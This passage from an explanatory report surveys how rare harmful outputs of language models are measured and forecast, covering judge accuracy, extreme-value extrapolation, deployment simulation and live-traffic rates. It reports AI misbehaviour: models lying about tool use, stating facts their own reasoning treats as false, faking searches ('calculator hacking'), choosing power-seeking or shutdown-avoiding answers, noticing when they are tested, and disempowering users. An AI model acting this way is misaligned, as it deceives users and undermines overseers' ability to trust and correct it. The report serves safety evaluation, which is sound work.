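| Harmful requests | 1–2% | 2–4% | 14–17% |
| Harmful text inserted partway through a response | 3–7% | 3–7% | 3–6% |

Sel and colleagues conclude that the gains come mostly from learning to backtrack, not from the judge's accuracy. That fits the second row, but in the first row the weaker judge roughly doubled the rate of harm.

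It makes sense that the method tolerates random mistakes. If a judge reverses 18% of its verdicts at random, the average difference in reward between a safe response and an uncorrected violation shrinks from 2 to 1.28, but safe responses still earn more. A judge that always approves one kind of harm, however, would reward that harm every time. These two judges could have the same accuracy. Accuracy also combines false alarms with missed harms, which affect training differently.

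The experiment also doesn't test how a harm limit fails. Its training rewards each response relative to others in the same group, so the judge only has to rank them correctly, but enforcing a harm limit requires accurate absolute estimates.

### How low the measured rates went

None of these studies measured a trained model's harm rate near one in 10,000 with an estimator independent of the training signal. Sel and colleagues report harm rates in whole percentages. Pandit and colleagues' model had a harm rate above 5% according to human verdicts, and the other independent checks compare pairs of models. InferenceGuard's result with Beaver comes closest in sample size, but it relies on the method's own cost model.

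Such a measurement is possible because the weights of these models are open. Testers could sample 30,000 responses and have people check the ones an independent judge flags, or they could use Angell and colleagues' importance sampling. Running either test on models trained with several limits on learned cost would show whether a stricter limit lowers the rate of rare harm.

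## Forecasts and measured rates in deployment

A test of a few thousand prompts can miss the rare prompts that produce most of the harm in deployment, even if the developer accurately measures the query risk of every prompt in the test. Developers have tried to account for these rare prompts by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a test and by using the new model to replay real conversations.

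### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the query risks of a small set of test prompts to predict the highest query risk in a much larger set. (They call query risk the elicitation probability.) Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the query risk $p$ of each test prompt and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
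2. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with the fraction $S$ of test prompts that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, these fractions run from 1/1,000 to 10/1,000.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, where the slope $a$ is negative.
4. For a deployment of $n$ prompts, set $S = 1/n$. The predicted top score is $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$, which converts back to a query risk of $p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

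The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of $S$ falls in a straight line at high scores.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the top query risk by the same factor. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a query risk of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, a factor of 2/3. Applying that factor three more times gives exponents of −2.67, −1.78 and −1.19, so the forecast top risk is 0.2% among 10,000 prompts, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

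The same line implies a harm rate of about 1.3 in a million, averaged over all prompts. About 90% of that rate comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, so the average query risk in a test of 1,000 prompts would usually be several times too low. But the extrapolation is sensitive to chance. If the one-in-1,000 risk had come out as 0.0003 instead of 0.0001, a line through these two points would put the top risk among 100,000 prompts at 6.1% instead of 1.7%. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

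### How far off the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. Sampling enough responses to measure the risk of every request would have taken too much computation, so in the main experiments they used the exact probability that the model would respond with one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

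The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

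The researchers also forecast the probability of at least one harmful response when the model answers each of $n$ requests once. This probability is closer to a harm rate, because when it is small it is roughly $n$ times the harm rate. Forecasts from 1,000 requests had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 20. The largest deployments in this test had 500,000 requests, which they drew with replacement from the original 100,000.

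A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harm because a model can give the same instructions with different wording. A smaller experiment therefore checked for a keyword instead, using 100 to 500 sampled responses to each of 10,000 requests. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the average absolute error was also 0.17, which suggests that the top query risks were in the tens of per cent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about forecasting a top risk of one in 10,000.

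Another test used 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that gave the model different jobs and personalities. The model then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the normal fit. When no test prompt had pushed that probability above one half, the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

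None of these experiments used a learned critic. A critic could estimate the query risks with little compute, but the fit uses only the ten highest-scoring prompts, which are likely to include some whose risk the critic overestimates. The fit would also leave out prompts whose risk the critic badly underestimates.

### Why forecasts are usually too high, and when they are too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, split the forecast error into parts. If the error is the forecast top score minus the actual top score, then

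$$\text{error} \;=\; \text{rank term} + \text{curvature term} - \text{occupancy term} + \text{remainder}.$$

- The **rank term** comes from fitting a line to a few top scores. Its average is positive for almost any practical choice of test size and deployment size, so it pushes forecasts up.
- The **curvature term** appears when the true tail bends away from a straight line. It raises the forecast if high scores thin out faster than the line assumes, and lowers it if they thin out more slowly.
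- The **occupancy term** appears when the deployment contains a rare, high-risk kind of prompt that the test missed. It makes the forecast too low.
- The **remainder** shrinks as the test grows if the tail is smooth enough, but it can be large for other tails.

The forecasts are biased upward even when the tail is perfectly straight. Suppose the scores are exponentially distributed, with $\ln S$ falling by 1 for each unit of score. The highest score in a large test then exceeds the tenth highest by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/9 = 2.83$ on average. The method assigns these two scores fractions that differ by a factor of ten, or 2.30 in natural logarithms, so the fitted line tends to rise too fast. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that about two thirds of the forecasts of top risk were too high.

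It is more dangerous for the test to miss a whole kind of prompt. Suppose 0.15% of prompts are of a high-risk kind, the test has 100 prompts and the deployment has 2,000. The test has an 86% chance of containing no high-risk prompts, while the deployment has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts and may lie on a straight line with no sign of the danger. Importance sampling fails in a similar way when its proposal distribution rarely produces one kind of harm.

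Schwarzer and Niekum try to correct this by fine-tuning the model to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and the actual top scores. At first, models often became predictable by getting worse on many prompts, because raising the actual risk also closes the gap when the forecast is too high. They therefore block any update that would raise a prompt's risk.

In the first experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, was given a secret password and told never to reveal it. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, and a few were optimized attacks that were usually absent from the test set. On passwords that the model had not seen in training, fine-tuning cut the squared error of the log-probability forecast about 60-fold, or the error itself about eightfold. Ordinary fine-tuning against leaks made the worst leak just as unlikely, but it cut the squared forecast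 error less than 20-fold and changed the model's behaviour in everyday conversation more than 100 times as much.

In the second experiment, a program was trained to cross a grid while avoiding traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. The new method reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it 15-fold. After a further correction to the forecasts, the reduction was 52-fold with the new method and 26-fold with fine-tuning. The training data in both experiments contained the rare, high-risk cases. The method can therefore make a known kind of failure easier to forecast, but neither experiment tested it on a kind that was missing from the training data.

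### Forecasts without a fitted line

Angell and colleagues forecast the risk of unseen prompts directly from the query risks that they estimated by importance sampling. If a fraction $F(\tau)$ of test prompts have a query risk of at most $\tau$, the probability that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n .$$

If 2 in 1,000 test prompts exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds it is about 86%.

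One experiment used 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. It took a random 30% (about 2,300 prompts) as the test set and forecast the risk of the other 5,400. The forecasts were reliable at several thresholds, but this was an easy test because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and almost every request had rewordings in both. It shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, but it didn't test new kinds of request. The formula can't extrapolate to risks higher than any in the test set. If no test prompt exceeds the threshold, the forecast is zero for a deployment of any size.

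### A forecast compared with a real release

OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often a model misbehaves with the rates it measured after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. A language-model judge labels these responses in 20 categories of misbehaviour, and the flagged fraction is the forecast. After release, the same judge labels the new model's real responses to give the measured rate.

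The main test was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The table shows rates per 100,000 responses for eight of the 20 categories.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Measured after release | Previous model, GPT-5.2 |
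|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

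OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in the forecast for calculator hacking. In this behavior, the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search.

Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Many rates had barely changed, which makes that assumption hard to improve on. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in eight. Over three releases, the simulation also predicted the direction of large changes correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons for disallowed content, compared with 7 for a set of prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they had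 caused failures before.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own real conversations. The rates in the regenerated responses differed from the measured rates, which a perfect simulation would have reproduced. This mismatch explained most of the largest errors, and without it the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in users' prompts between the two models contributed less to the errors.

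Tools are hard to simulate because their results depend on files and websites that keep changing. In a separate test on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another language model imitated the tools. When this simulator had access to the original session, the matching code and records of past tool results, a model could tell real sessions from simulated ones no better than chance.

The comparison does not test the judge, because the same judge produced the forecast and the measured rate. If the judge misses half of the harmful responses, both rates are half what they should be and the forecast still looks accurate. If it wrongly flags 2 in 100,000 harmless responses as extremism, those false alarms would account for more than 40% of the measured rate of extremism. OpenAI had validated the judges for earlier releases, but Williams and colleagues caution that the judges may be imperfect.

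The method is also limited when harms are rare, because it counts them in direct samples. At the forecast rate for extremism, 200,000 simulated responses would contain about three cases. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

Outside testers can't replay private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models respond to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of flagged responses with OpenAI's own measurements. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of those measurements. Errors were about 37 times larger in the categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

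### Published rates from live traffic

Developers have published few rates for rare harms in real use, and the rates do not all measure the same thing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated system to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chat model, for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of the most common type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives more exact figures. The table puts these rates on one scale.

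| Source | What the judge or classifier looks for | Rate per 100,000 | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Disallowed sexual content from the model | 110 | Responses |
| Williams and colleagues | Unsafe help with self-harm from the model | 3.7 | Responses |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in the user | 10 | Messages |
| OpenAI | The same signs | 70 | Weekly users |
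| OpenAI | Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in the user | 50 | Messages |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 150 | Weekly users |
| BOOM, on Sharma and colleagues | Potential to distort the user's view of reality | 77 | Conversations |
| BOOM, on Sharma and colleagues | Potential to distort the user's actions | 17 | Conversations |

Only the first two rows are harm rates, and they come from a sample of about 700,000 conversations in March 2026. The sample leaves out conversations with business customers, calls made directly to the model by software, conversations with attached files, and conversations with users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Harm may be more or less common in the excluded conversations and calls.

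OpenAI's 2025 figures describe the people using the model. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users, and 0.15% of that is 1.2 million people a week. The harm rate would be the share of messages that show distress multiplied by the share of those that get a bad response. For the second share, OpenAI gives only the change, estimating that an update reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80% in real traffic.

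Clinicians checked part of this work by reviewing more than 1,800 responses. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. Their review does not confirm the estimate for real traffic, because it used especially difficult conversations and compared the new model with a different older model from the one in that estimate. OpenAI warns that its prevalence estimates may change materially, and that detecting a useful share of rare cases means accepting false alarms, the low-specificity problem discussed earlier.

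Sharma and colleagues measure potential harm because they usually can't see what a user did after the conversation. Privacy restrictions also prevent them from following a user across conversations. They found some evidence of actual harm, including users who sent messages the model had drafted and later regretted it.

In their study, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. A reward model trained on such ratings could therefore reward the behaviour that a harm limit is meant to reduce. In a separate test on synthetic prompts, a reward model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes scored more disempowering responses above less disempowering ones.

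### What live traffic adds and leaves out

Real users produce situations that testers did not think of. Some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it answered yes for at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of standard tests, but for only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

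Collecting more responses also helps, but even large samples are small for measuring the rarest harms. If none of 700,000 independent responses were flagged, the 95% upper bound on the flagged rate would still be about 4 in a million, by the rule of three.

Checking more traffic won't reveal a harm that the classifier does not recognize. OpenAI notes that signs of risk may be subtle or spread across several messages. A classifier that labels one response at a time can miss harm that builds up over a conversation.

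A rate measured in deployment also applies only to the model that produced it. Over four successive versions of GPT-5, from the original to GPT-5.4, the measured rate of hateful content was 11, 38, 18 and 39 per 100,000 responses. Using each version's rate to predict the next would have been wrong by a factor of at least two every time.
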